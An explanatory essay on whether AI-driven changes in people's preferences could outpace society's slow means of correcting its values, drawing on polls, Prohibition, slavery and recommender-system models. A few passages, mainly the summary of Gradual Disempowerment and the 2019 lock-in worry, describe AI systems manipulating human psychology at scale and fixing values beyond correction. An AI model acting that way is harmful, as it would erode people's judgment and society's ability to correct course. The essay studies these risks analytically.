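# Speed of AI-induced preference change and the loss of slow cultural feedback

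## The claim that values could change too fast to correct

AI-induced preference change is a shift in what people want, or in how they judge things, caused by an AI system choosing what they see or talking with them. Software that picks posts, videos and songs has influenced people this way for years, and chatbots now do too. Besides asking how large these shifts are and whether they do harm, one can ask how fast they happen and whether the speed is itself a problem.

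In 1996, 27% of American adults thought same-sex marriage should be legal. The share reached 71% by 2022 and has since slipped to 65%, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Court cases, elections and family arguments continued throughout those three decades. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered users' feeds on the social network X for seven days. This moved users' feelings toward the opposing party about as far as the researchers estimate Americans' feelings move in three years. The two measures are not on the same scale, since one is the share of adults who hold a view and the other is the average feeling among volunteers, so the comparison here is only between a change that took decades and one that took a week.

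Societies have often adopted values they later regretted, and they had years or generations to notice. The slow pace of change may be part of what made noticing possible. If so, feeds, chatbots and more capable AI systems might take that time away by changing preferences faster than people and institutions can respond.

### The terms

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the example of YouTube's recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan of one singer over a single weekend. Suppose that on Friday the listener would have picked this singer about as often as any other, and by Sunday picks nobody else. This is a change in *preference*, which is what a person would choose or rate higher at a given time. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular issue, person or group, such as the listener's new opinion of the singer's rivals. A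 *value*, such as security or benevolence, is broader, lasts longer and guides many preferences.

The listener's values have probably not changed. Kanwal and Tran treat values as the most abstract of four layers, above short-term wants, practical goals and identity, and the layers can conflict. Most experiments on AI influence measure attitudes, so they provide only indirect evidence about values.

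YouTube did not cause the whole change either. A friend might have played the same album on Saturday night. The *induced preference shift* is the part that the system caused, measured against a *baseline*, which is how the same listener would have turned out without the system. Nobody can observe the baseline for a single person, so researchers estimate it from a control group or a model. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) approximate it by simulating a system that shows items at random. They also consider a cruder baseline, the preferences a user started with, but using it makes every change suspect, including changes that would have happened anyway.

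Let u be the person's preferences after a time T with the system, and b the preferences the person would have had by then without it. The induced shift is u − b, and its *speed* is the size of that difference divided by T. T is calendar time rather than clicks or hours of use, because friends, newspapers and parliaments take calendar time to respond.

The listener gets feedback by being tired on Monday, being teased by a friend, or growing bored of the favourite song. The equivalent for a society is *cultural feedback*, the processes by which it notices the effects of a change in values and resists, revises or reverses that change. The *correction delay* is the time between the change and the first effective response.

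A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items, such as posts or videos, each user sees. Its goal is generally to keep the user engaged, for instance by getting more clicks. In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A recommender's policy chooses the next list of items based on what the system has shown and what the user picked.

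### Where the worry comes from

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, were discussing versions of this worry online by the late 2010s. One version was that even a well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development would fall behind.

A 2019 comment drew on history to question the "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity could build advanced AI but holds off, perhaps for a very long time, while it works out what it values. The commenter had come to doubt that values settle down if people simply wait. China's Cultural Revolution, the campaign of 1966 to 1976 in which young Red Guards publicly shamed teachers and officials, eventually died down. But the commenter warned that new technologies arriving during the long wait could end the historical tendency of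 "Cultural Revolutions" to dissipate. The commenter also feared that a society going through such an episode might abandon the wait and rush to build a superintelligent system with the values of the moment fixed into it. Another participant expected long-run trends to prevail, arguing that societies tend to turn against slavery, torture and official racism as they grow richer.

The closest published statement of the whole worry is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, which treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. AI systems can produce and test these variants with far more computing power than anyone has used for this before. They could find weak points in human psychology more efficiently, and refine conspiracy theories or absolutist moral doctrines until they spread very well. Customs that took centuries to balance competing interests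 could give way to something more immediately appealing. Societies would also have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", the resistance people build by living through harm, as they slowly did with spam email and online radicalisation. *Gradual Disempowerment* counts this acceleration as a separate danger from any change in *which* ideas win. Even systems that optimised only for what people find appealing could produce an appealing but deeply harmful culture, simply because they work so quickly and efficiently.

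In January 2026, Sornette, Lera and Wu made a related claim in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, though the paper is more about conflicting values than changing ones. They say societies have always pursued incompatible aims, and could tolerate this because feedback was slow, economic and political life were partly separate, and there was a lot of institutional friction. The resulting damage was often local and gradual, and people could undo at least some of it. Artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would shorten these timescales, they argue, and so remove this margin of error. One of their precedents is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another within milliseconds set off extreme swings in the market.

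### The argument in steps

These writings differ in emphasis, but an argument with four premises and a conclusion can be assembled from them:

1. Past ideological change was slow relative to the means that societies had of correcting it.
2. The slowness was a condition of the correction, and not a coincidence.
3. AI can raise the speed at which values change.
4. AI does not raise the speed of correction by as much.
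5. So errors of value may become permanent, or very large, before anyone can respond.

The argument assumes only that societies sometimes adopt values their own members would reject given more time and experience, and that being able to go back is worth something. It takes no side on which changes are errors. For example, people may see the dip in support for same-sex marriage since 2022 as a mistake or a correction, depending on whether they welcomed or opposed the earlier rise.

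Testing premise 1 requires knowing when a change in values began, when an effective response arrived, and how far the change had gone by then. Long-running opinion polls help, though a slow average change can hide faster changes in particular groups or years. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, and that the share of all Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable dropped seven points in a single year. Sornette and colleagues themselves cite the Covid-19 pandemic, when liberal democracies rapidly reversed their norms on health privacy and freedom of movement. Enough cases of that kind, in which the change far outpaced any response, would refute the premise.

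The opposite objection is that values have already been changing too fast for centuries. On this view, a society's norms are properly tested only when whole communities that live by them thrive or fail, which takes a long time. Activists have been changing norms faster than that since long before computers. If this is right, slow cultural feedback corrected past values less well than the claim assumes, and AI would worsen an old problem.

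Premise 2 is about causes, so it is harder to test. Any mechanism of correction that needs time to work would support it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one. Harmful ideas have always depended on human hosts, and those that badly undermined their communities tended to disappear when the communities lost out to rivals, which cannot happen in a fortnight. Better evidence would come from comparing whether societies reversed their fast changes less often than their slow ones, or with more difficulty. Evidence that people undid rapid upheavals just as rapidly, or that something unrelated to pace corrected them, would count against the premise. The optimist in the 2019 exchange suggested that wealth could do this. If prosperity eventually pulls societies toward similar norms, a temporary departure from those norms may not matter much, however quickly it happened.

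The useful evidence for premise 3 comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a system, compare them with a baseline, and follow them long enough to see whether the shift lasts. Showing that a system influences people proves little, since states and churches have always shaped the people who judge them. A shift may leave the population where it was if it fades within a month or moves different users in opposite directions. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that any recommender policy will have some influence on preferences, but that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

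AI might even slow changes in values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants closely aligned with a user's past preferences could anchor people to old values and slow the evolution of values across society. If heavy users' views changed less than those of comparable non-users, that would count against premise 3.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest case for premise 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, so they would become slower relative to technology. The paper compares this to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed rhythms. American regulators held a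 key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. On this account, learning by trial and error over human lifetimes becomes too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but people would still have to make the decisions at the speed of human brains.

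Sahoo's (2026) proposal for governing AI's effects on culture, in *Memetic Capture*, faces the same difficulty. It would give citizens' assemblies binding authority over how AI enters cultural life, with each meeting on an 18-month cycle, but Sahoo concedes that they cannot keep pace with deployment. Sahoo would therefore require permission before any new class of application is released. Premise 4 would look stronger if correction delays stayed the same while AI products turned over ever faster. It would look weaker if AI tools helped people identify harms, debate them and draft remedies quickly enough for correction to keep up with product turnover.

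The conclusion claims both that an error could become very large and that it could become permanent, and these claims need different support. Fast change and a late response are enough to make an error very large, but it becomes permanent only if something prevents its reversal. One possible obstacle, described in the 2019 comment, is a superintelligent system that holds a society to the values it had when it built the system.

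### Too fast for whom?

"Too fast" can refer to at least three clocks, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

For a single person, the shift is too fast if they act on a new preference before asking whether they want to have it. This can happen within hours or days. Acting first may also bias the later reflection. Research that Kanwal and Tran review found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. After buying the concert tickets, our weekend listener may be a poor judge on Monday of whether the enthusiasm was worth having.

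For a public, the relevant time is how long it takes to organise a response. People have to notice the change, agree that something is wrong, and get a newspaper, a regulator or a legislature to act, which takes months at best and usually years. Sahoo sees another obstacle that is not strictly about speed. People may never feel a change in what they want as a loss, the way they would feel losing a job. Boycotts, public consultations and elections all rely on somebody feeling wronged. A slow shift could go unchallenged for the same reason, so a failed public response does not by itself show that the change was too fast.

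The slowest form of cultural feedback is the turnover of generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people's core values form under the conditions of their early lives, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Each generation can then judge its parents' values afresh, having grown up with the results. If values shifted in every age group within a few years, hardly anyone would be left whose outlook had formed independently of the shift. But if Inglehart is right that core values form early, they should be hard to change in adults, whether by AI or anything else, and the fast shifts recorded in experiments may mostly involve shallower preferences.

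A change can be too fast for one kind of correction but slow enough for another. If a feed sways voters in the last week of a campaign, they have little time to think before voting, but the public has until the next election to regret the result and organise against it. If an assistant nudges all its users slightly in one direction for fifteen years, each of them has ample time to reflect, but the change is complete before a child born at the start is old enough to vote.

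## How fast values changed before AI, and what corrected them

Generational turnover slowly corrects changes in values, but it has also caused much of the change that societies later had to judge. Social scientists call this *cohort replacement*, and it can shift a society's average values even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose 2% of adults die each year and the same number of people turn 18. If the newcomers are 20 points more likely to support some policy than the people they replace, overall support rises by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points a year, or 4 points in a decade. This turnover could raise support by at most 2 points a year, and only if every newcomer supported the policy and everyone who died had opposed it.

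Inglehart's surveys of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands are the best-known example. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) classifies people who put order and stable prices first as materialists, and those who put free speech and a greater say at work first as post-materialists. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

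The young did not grow more materialist as they aged, so these societies became less materialist as the oldest groups died. High inflation pushed every age group toward materialism for a while, but each later returned to roughly where it had been. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one across the six countries in the early 1970s and had lost their lead by 2006. Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, found that generational replacement was the major force behind the trend in France, Italy and Ireland up to 1990, and that it contributed in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark.

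### Do adults change their minds?

Cohort replacement can be the main source of value change only if most adults keep the values they have. Ordinary polls cannot show whether they do, because each poll questions a new sample. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed some respondents three times over four years. They took 183 questions asked from 2006 to 2014, on subjects from abortion to how often people socialise in bars, and compared two accounts of how adults answer. The *settled dispositions* account holds that each person's answers vary around a fixed tendency, while the *active updating* account holds that a change of mind becomes the new starting point.

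Call a person's answers in the three interviews y₁, y₂ and y₃. Kiley and Vaisey predicted the last answer from the other two:

predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are overall, and φ measures how much weight the more recent answer should get. If people's answers only fluctuate temporarily, the first two interviews are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change for good, the second interview is more informative and φ rises toward 1.

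For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If none of them had lastingly changed their minds, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview by chance. 147 did, so about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, seem to have made a lasting change. About 40% of the 183 questions showed no lasting change at all, and no question showed lasting change in more than 5% of people.

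Four years is a short time in which to detect change in people. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six panel studies, some of which had followed people for decades, and found lasting but small changes on most questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, put Lersch's average at about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this would come to 3.5 points a decade if everyone moved in the same direction. Edelmann and colleagues then examined 609 questions from five countries, setting aside random fluctuation. On the median question, about 9% of the remaining variation in people's answers came from individuals changing during the study, and the rest came from differences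 that existed when it began.

These studies support Inglehart's view that adults' values mostly stay stable, at least under the influences people encountered in those years. But Kiley and Vaisey's method detects only changes in people relative to one another. If something shifted everyone's answers by the same amount in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay at 0.5. An AI assistant that nudged all its users the same way could have this effect.

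### A fast case

American support for same-sex marriage rose faster than cohort replacement alone can explain, so millions of adults must have changed their minds. In Gallup's polls, support grew by about a point a year from 1996 to 2009, when it reached 40%, and then by about 2.4 points a year until 2022. The later rate exceeds the 2-point ceiling in the example above, which assumed that the young and the dying disagreed completely. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 support same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. With that 26-point gap, cohort replacement would add only about half a point a year.

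In Kiley and Vaisey's interviews, answers to all six questions on gay rights showed that some adults had changed their minds and kept their new views. This happened during years when Barack Obama and other Democratic leaders endorsed gay marriage and a number of Republicans followed. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but mainly through cohort replacement, which doesn't depend on persuading adults.

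Single polls can make such changes look faster than they are. Gallup found 28% support for same-sex marriage in March 2005 and 39% six weeks later, but it is unlikely that a tenth of the country changed its mind in between. The fall in support since 2022 is also not large relative to the 4-point margin of error, although five yearly readings of 71, 71, 69, 68 and 65 are hard to explain by chance.

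By the 2010s many Americans were getting news from software-ranked feeds, so the later years don't cleanly represent life before AI either. Broadstreet's *Social change* describes other quick shifts from that decade, including a turn in 2018 from mostly sceptical to mostly supportive views of Black Lives Matter, and connects that movement and #MeToo with the spread of social media. The years from 1996 to 2009, when support rose by about a point a year, are a better guide to fast change without much influence from algorithms.

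### What pushed back, and how soon

The public can react within months when a government goes further than people want. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) models this for government spending. P* is the level of spending people want, and P is the actual level. When pollsters ask whether the government should spend more or less, the answers reflect the difference, R = P* − P. If spending rises and P* stays the same, R falls, and politicians who want to be re-elected notice that support for more spending has dropped.

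Wlezien checked this against American budgets from 1977 to 1991. For every 1% that Congress added to defence appropriations, net support for more defence spending (the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much") fell by 2.7 points. Most of the drop already appeared in polls taken just after the budget decision. For social spending, the drop was only 0.18 points for each 1%. People reacted mostly to total social spending, with little sign that they followed particular programmes. The study had only fifteen yearly observations, but Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found the same pattern in Britain and Canada.

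People respond to budgets even when they pay no attention to them. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien credit newspaper and television coverage, which gives a fairly good signal of where policy is heading. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues think people need even less information, because most know which party holds the White House and roughly what it stands for, and they infer the rest.

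*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same team, gives a simple example in which the share of voters who want the government to do more changes even though no voter changes their mind. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of voters are to the left of 30, a third are between the parties, and a third are to the right of 70. Under a Democratic president, only the left-hand third wants the government to do more. Under a Republican, the middle third joins them, and the share rises from 33% to 67%. It falls back when the White House changes hands again, which the paper assumes happens every 8 to 12 years.

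This also means that the thermostat, the fastest correction political scientists have measured, does little about changes in values. It brings policy back toward what people want. If P* itself moves, the public starts pushing policy toward the new level, and nothing in the mechanism moves P* back. Atkinson and colleagues find that the model fails on racial equality, women's equality and gay rights, where opinion has moved in one direction for decades regardless of which party governed. The recent dip in support for same-sex marriage does not look thermostatic either. Support slipped under a Democratic president, as the model would predict, but it kept slipping after a Republican took office.

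Organised counter-movements try to change what people want, and they can form within a year. In March 1972 Congress sent the states the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have barred governments from discriminating by sex. It needed 38 states, and 30 ratified it within a year. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, launched the STOP ERA campaign in autumn 1972. Only five more states ratified the amendment over the next four years, several voted to withdraw their ratification, and it missed its final deadline in 1982.

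Opponents of same-sex marriage were about as quick. A Massachusetts court ruled in its favour in November 2003, and a year later voters in eleven states added bans to their constitutions on a single day. Those bans lasted about a decade and did not stop opinion from shifting. But the opposition has continued. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years as GOP acceptance*, report that lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently proposed measures for a ban, most of which stalled, and that the Supreme Court turned away an appeal to overturn its 2015 ruling.

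Elections give the public a chance to correct course every two or four years. Courts have no timetable, and their delays vary widely. The US Supreme Court allowed schools to expel children who refused to salute the flag in 1940 and reversed itself in 1943. It upheld laws against gay sex in 1986 and struck such laws down in 2003. It accepted racial segregation in 1896 and did not reject it in public schools until 1954. The flag ruling was reversed quickly because of what followed it. Mobs attacked Jehovah's Witnesses, who had brought the case, in the weeks after the ruling, and by 1942 three of the justices who had joined it had said in print that it was wrong.

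Correction by a new generation takes longest. Inglehart estimates that it takes 15 or 20 years for people with a different upbringing to begin entering the electorate. The young may also be the most loyal supporters of a new value. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazi regime were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The regime lasted only twelve years before military defeat ended it, and later generations learned something else at school, but many of the people it had taught kept the belief for half a century. Of the historical cases here, this one shows most clearly that a rapid change in values can last, though the Nazis achieved it by controlling schools, youth groups and the press all at once.

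### Prohibition, from ratification to repeal

Prohibition shows several of these corrections acting on one decision. The American temperance movement had campaigned against alcohol for most of a century before the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment on 16 January 1919. A nationwide ban on making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks took effect a year later. The states repealed the ban by ratifying the Twenty-first Amendment on 5 December 1933, nearly fifteen years after they ratified the Eighteenth.

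Different people noticed different harms, and at very different times:

| When | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1920 | Brewers, saloon keepers and their workers; the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment | Workers and owners lost their livelihoods at once. The Association objected to the growth of federal power before the ban had even started. |
| 1923 | New York's legislature and Governor Al Smith | Repealed the state's own enforcement law after liquor cases had clogged its courts. |
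| 1926–1927 | Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner | Publicly blamed deaths on the poisons that federal rules required in industrial alcohol, which bootleggers were reselling as drink. |
| 1929 | Pauline Sabin, a Republican organiser who had supported the ban | Founded a women's organisation for repeal, arguing that the law had bred contempt for law and had not protected the young. |
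| 1931 | The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover had appointed | Documented widespread evasion and corruption, but advised against repeal. |
| 1930–1932 | Business leaders and politicians in the Depression | Wanted the jobs and the tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring. |
| 1932 | John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller and a large donor to the temperance cause | Announced that he now favoured repeal, because crime and disrespect for the law had outweighed the benefits. |

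The people who lost their jobs knew immediately that the ban hurt them. Sabin and Rockefeller had wanted Prohibition to work, and changed sides after watching it for about a decade. Some of the evidence could not have come sooner. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. The ban would therefore have looked much more successful in 1921 than in 1929.

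Public opinion on Prohibition probably shifted well before the law did. In postal polls by the magazine *Literary Digest*, about a fifth of those who replied wanted outright repeal in 1922 and about two-fifths in 1930. The magazine's samples were poor, as its wrong forecast of the 1936 presidential election showed, so the trend is more informative than the levels. Congress had failed to redistribute House seats after the 1920 census, and rural districts, which tended to favour Prohibition, kept more than their share of power until the election of 1932.

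As late as 1930, Morris Sheppard, the senator who had sponsored the Prohibition amendment, said repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Then the Depression deepened, and the Democrats won the 1932 election on a promise of repeal. Congress sent the new amendment to specially elected state conventions, bypassing legislatures that might have blocked it. The conventions ratified it in less than ten months.

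Time mattered, but it did not guarantee repeal. If the economy had stayed strong, Prohibition might have lasted much longer, even with its harms plainly visible. Repeal was also easier because most adults in 1933 could remember legal drinking and compare it with the ban. After sixty years of Prohibition, few people could have done so.

### Was it the slowness?

Prohibition fits the claim that correction needs time, but cases that don't fit are easy to find. Communism in Eastern Europe collapsed within a few months in 1989, after decades of little apparent change. In *Now Out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) explains this through *preference falsification*, which means hiding what one wants because admitting it is dangerous or embarrassing. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting openly before that person will join.

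In a hypothetical society of ten people, each person joins a protest once a certain share of the population is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, but 10% is not enough to bring in anyone else, and the regime looks secure. Then the second person has a bad encounter with the police and becomes willing to join at 10%. With two people protesting, the third joins, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold had been 30%, the same incident would have produced only two protesters. An outsider could hardly have told the two societies apart beforehand. When German pollsters later asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, only 5% said yes, while another 18% said they had, but not so fast.

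A similar process can speed up changes in social norms. According to an article published on Naked Capitalism (2021) about the abandonment of norms against homosexuality, embracing a new norm becomes easier as the group that openly does so grows larger and more visible, until the old norm collapses. Part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage may have been people admitting to a view they already held.

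Kuran's account challenges the idea that slowness made correction possible. Under communism, decades passed with very little correction because people could not find out how many others shared their doubts. Once they could, correction took only weeks. But these cascades depend on private dissent that people formed earlier and kept. The East Germans who protested in October 1989 already disliked the regime. If the government had changed what they privately wanted, as well as what they dared to say, they would have had no hidden dissent to reveal.

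*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) found no public backlash against advances in gay rights, which is evidence against the idea that slow reform is also safer because it provokes less backlash. The study used online experiments that told people about such advances, and surveys before and after the Supreme Court's marriage rulings of June 2013. It found no backlash even among groups expected to react badly, such as people already hostile to gay men and lesbians. Gallup also found little change around the Court's 2015 ruling, with support for same-sex marriage at 60% in May of that year, 58% just after the decision and 61% the following spring.

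Other reforms have gone differently. The economist Brian Wheaton found that after a state adopted its own Equal Rights Amendment, the share of men who supported gender equality fell by 15 percentage points. One possible explanation for the difference is that backlash depends on whether leaders organise it. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage began seven years after the court's decision and is concentrated among Republicans, which suggests a change in what party leaders and activists are saying more than a public reaction to sudden change. If that is right, people do not automatically resist a change because it is fast, and there is less reason to expect that the public would notice if AI systems were changing its values too quickly.

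Slavery is the hardest case for the view that slow change gives societies time to correct their values. It lasted for thousands of years. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it in 1688, but the United States did not abolish it until 1865. Between 1790 and 1860, the number of people enslaved in the country grew from about 700,000 to almost 4 million. The harm was always easy to see. Enslaved people ran away, rebelled and testified about it, but they could not vote or sue, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused even to discuss petitions against slavery. A society can have centuries to correct itself and still fail to do so if the people who bear the harm have no say. The slow pace of opinion helped the slaveholders, and it took a war to end slavery.

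### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson objects that values were changing too fast long before AI. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he separates two kinds of cultural evolution. Firms, tools and recipes compete within a society, and people copy whatever works, which goes very well. But a whole society tends to share its norms and status markers, so they face a test only when societies with bad norms shrink, lose wars or get absorbed.

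This test works if there are many separate cultures, if bad norms are punished severely, and if neither the norms nor the surrounding conditions change too quickly. Hanson argues that all of these conditions have weakened over the last few centuries. Thousands of peasant cultures merged into nations, whose elites have since merged into something close to a single world culture. Peace, wealth and medicine let societies survive with norms that would once have ruined them. Technology keeps changing the surrounding conditions, and people now admire activists who overturn inherited norms. Values then drift, and the 'drift' is more likely to be harmful than useful. Hanson's main evidence is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen too low to replace the population. He expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to become dominant if nothing changes.

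The anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records of small societies in New Guinea, where groups often broke up or died out, to estimate that a useful trait would take some 500 to 1,000 years to spread by one group replacing another. At that rate, as Hanson would agree, almost any change in values within a lifetime is too fast for this kind of selection to correct, including every change described so far in this section.

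The 500-year figure can also be used against Hanson, because if selection among cultures takes that long, it cannot have ended Prohibition after fifteen years or compulsory flag salutes after three. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader case against this kind of explanation in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), more than a decade before Hanson's essay. Pinker points out that societies do not reproduce by copying themselves, as organisms do, and that people invent new customs on purpose rather than by random mutation, argue about them and drop the ones they dislike. On this view, a society can revise a norm without any culture having to die out.

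Pinker's account fits the cases above better, since in nearly all of them somebody complained and was eventually heard. Hanson's worry is more persuasive for harms that nobody in particular feels. Low birth rates injure no identifiable person, so nobody is in a position to alert the newspapers as the New York medical examiner did. The norms that help a culture survive can also differ from those its members would endorse on reflection. Slaveholding societies, for example, competed successfully for millennia, and cultural selection working perfectly might have kept them.

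### What correction needed besides time

History only partly supports the argument's second premise, that correction depended on slowness. Converts such as Sabin needed years of experience, and children need most of two decades to grow up. But the flag-salute ruling lasted three years and American slavery lasted more than two centuries, a difference that a shortage of time can't plausibly explain. People reversed mistakes fairly quickly where dissenters still held the older view or had worked out a better one, people with influence could see the harm, and a court, an election or an amendment procedure could undo the decision. Without these conditions, extra time mostly allowed the harm to continue.

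With all of them in place, correction still took years in most of these cases, and how far a value spreads before it is corrected depends on how fast it spreads as well as how long correction takes. Changes of a percentage point or two a year left time for correction. At two points a year, a view held by a quarter of the public needs more than twelve years to win a majority. In that time the country holds three presidential elections, and many of the people who disagree are still alive to object.

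## Models of how recommendations move preferences

Public opinion usually takes years to move, but a recommender system can act on one person hundreds of times a day. Several research groups have built mathematical models of how this affects the person's preferences. Researchers can use these models to work out how many recommendations a large shift takes, what slows or reverses it, and when a system that maximizes engagement would cause it.

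### Showing the same item again and again

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person and an item as arrows of length 1 in a space where each dimension stands for a quality of the content, such as how violent or romantic a film is. The person's arrow p points toward the mix of qualities the person likes, and the item's arrow q points toward the mix the item has. The person's liking for the item is the inner product p·q, which equals the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

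Preferences then change by *biased assimilation*, which means that people move toward content they already like and away from content they already dislike. After each item, the new preference is

p̃ = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

The step size η is a positive number that sets how strongly one exposure affects preferences. Because of the rescaling, an exposure changes only the arrow's direction.

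Suppose the system shows one item over and over to a person who mildly likes it, so that the angle θ between them is less than 90°. Split the person's arrow into a part along q, of length cos θ, and a part at right angles to q, of length sin θ. The update adds η cos θ to the first part and leaves the second alone, and rescaling shrinks both parts in the same proportion. The tangent of the new angle is therefore

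tan θ(new) = sin θ / [(1 + η) cos θ] = tan θ / (1 + η)

Each exposure divides the tangent by 1 + η, so t exposures divide it by (1 + η)ᵗ. (The paper's own statement of the result gives an exponent half this size, but its proof agrees with the formula here.)

A person who starts 60° away from a certain kind of video has a liking of 0.5 for it. For the angle to shrink to 10°, where the liking would be 0.98, the tangent of the angle has to fall from 1.73 to 0.18, a factor of 9.8. That takes about 230 exposures if η is 0.01, and 24 if η is 0.1.

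How many days this takes depends on how often the person sees such videos. With η at 0.01, the shift would take more than four years at one video a week and less than five days at fifty a day. Fifty of these weak videos a day would also move the person about five times as fast as one strong video a day with η at 0.1. So a platform can speed up a shift by showing more of these videos, without making any of them more persuasive.

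The shift also starts slowly if the person is nearly indifferent. Someone who starts at 89° has a liking of 0.02, which rises to only 0.05 after 100 exposures at η = 0.01, so anyone monitoring for problems would see very little change over the first hundred videos. It takes about 350 exposures to reach 60°, and then the 230 calculated above to go from 60° to 10°. The same videos would push a person who started at 91° the opposite way, toward complete dislike.

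People may become harder to influence as they see more. Dean and Morgenstern allow for this in a second version of their model, where the step size after t exposures is η/(t + s) and the constant s sets how quickly the step size falls. If η is 1 and s is 100, the step size starts at 0.01, as before, but moving from 60° to 10° now takes 883 exposures instead of 230. The shrinking step size delays the person's move to the item but does not prevent it.

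### Holding preferences still

In this model, a recommender can get high ratings with any item the person likes even slightly, because the person's preferences come to match it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the system's total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The system can do well while learning almost nothing about what the person originally wanted. If it gives each user the nearest item in its catalogue, users who started near the same item also lose the differences between them, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

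Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, keeping people's preferences where they started. They choose items at random, with probabilities that make the items' pulls on preferences cancel out. Showing the closest available item instead would still pull the person's preferences all the way to that item.

Suppose one item lies 30° to the left of the person and another lies 15° to the right. A single exposure pulls the person sideways in proportion to sin θ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the person and the item. This is 0.43 for the left item and 0.25 for the right. If the system shows the left item 37% of the time and the right item 63% of the time, the pulls balance on average.

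The balance also has to be stable. With one item 60° to each side, equal showings cancel out for a person exactly in the middle. But if that person drifts slightly left, they like the left item more and the right one less, so they keep drifting left. For two items at equal angles, the method works only if each is within 45°. In general, the system must show items with probabilities that make the person's starting direction the main eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, because repeated average updates turn an arrow toward that eigenvector.

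Keeping people's preferences near where they started requires a varied catalogue and people whose preferences shift less with each item over time. Otherwise, each new item keeps moving them away. The system must also know their starting preferences, which it can learn only by making recommendations that change them. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users never change on their own, so their starting preferences are also their baseline. Real people do change on their own, so a system that held their preferences still would itself be inducing a shift. The penalized recommender that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2022 tries to estimate the baseline instead.

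### Drifts that fade or reverse

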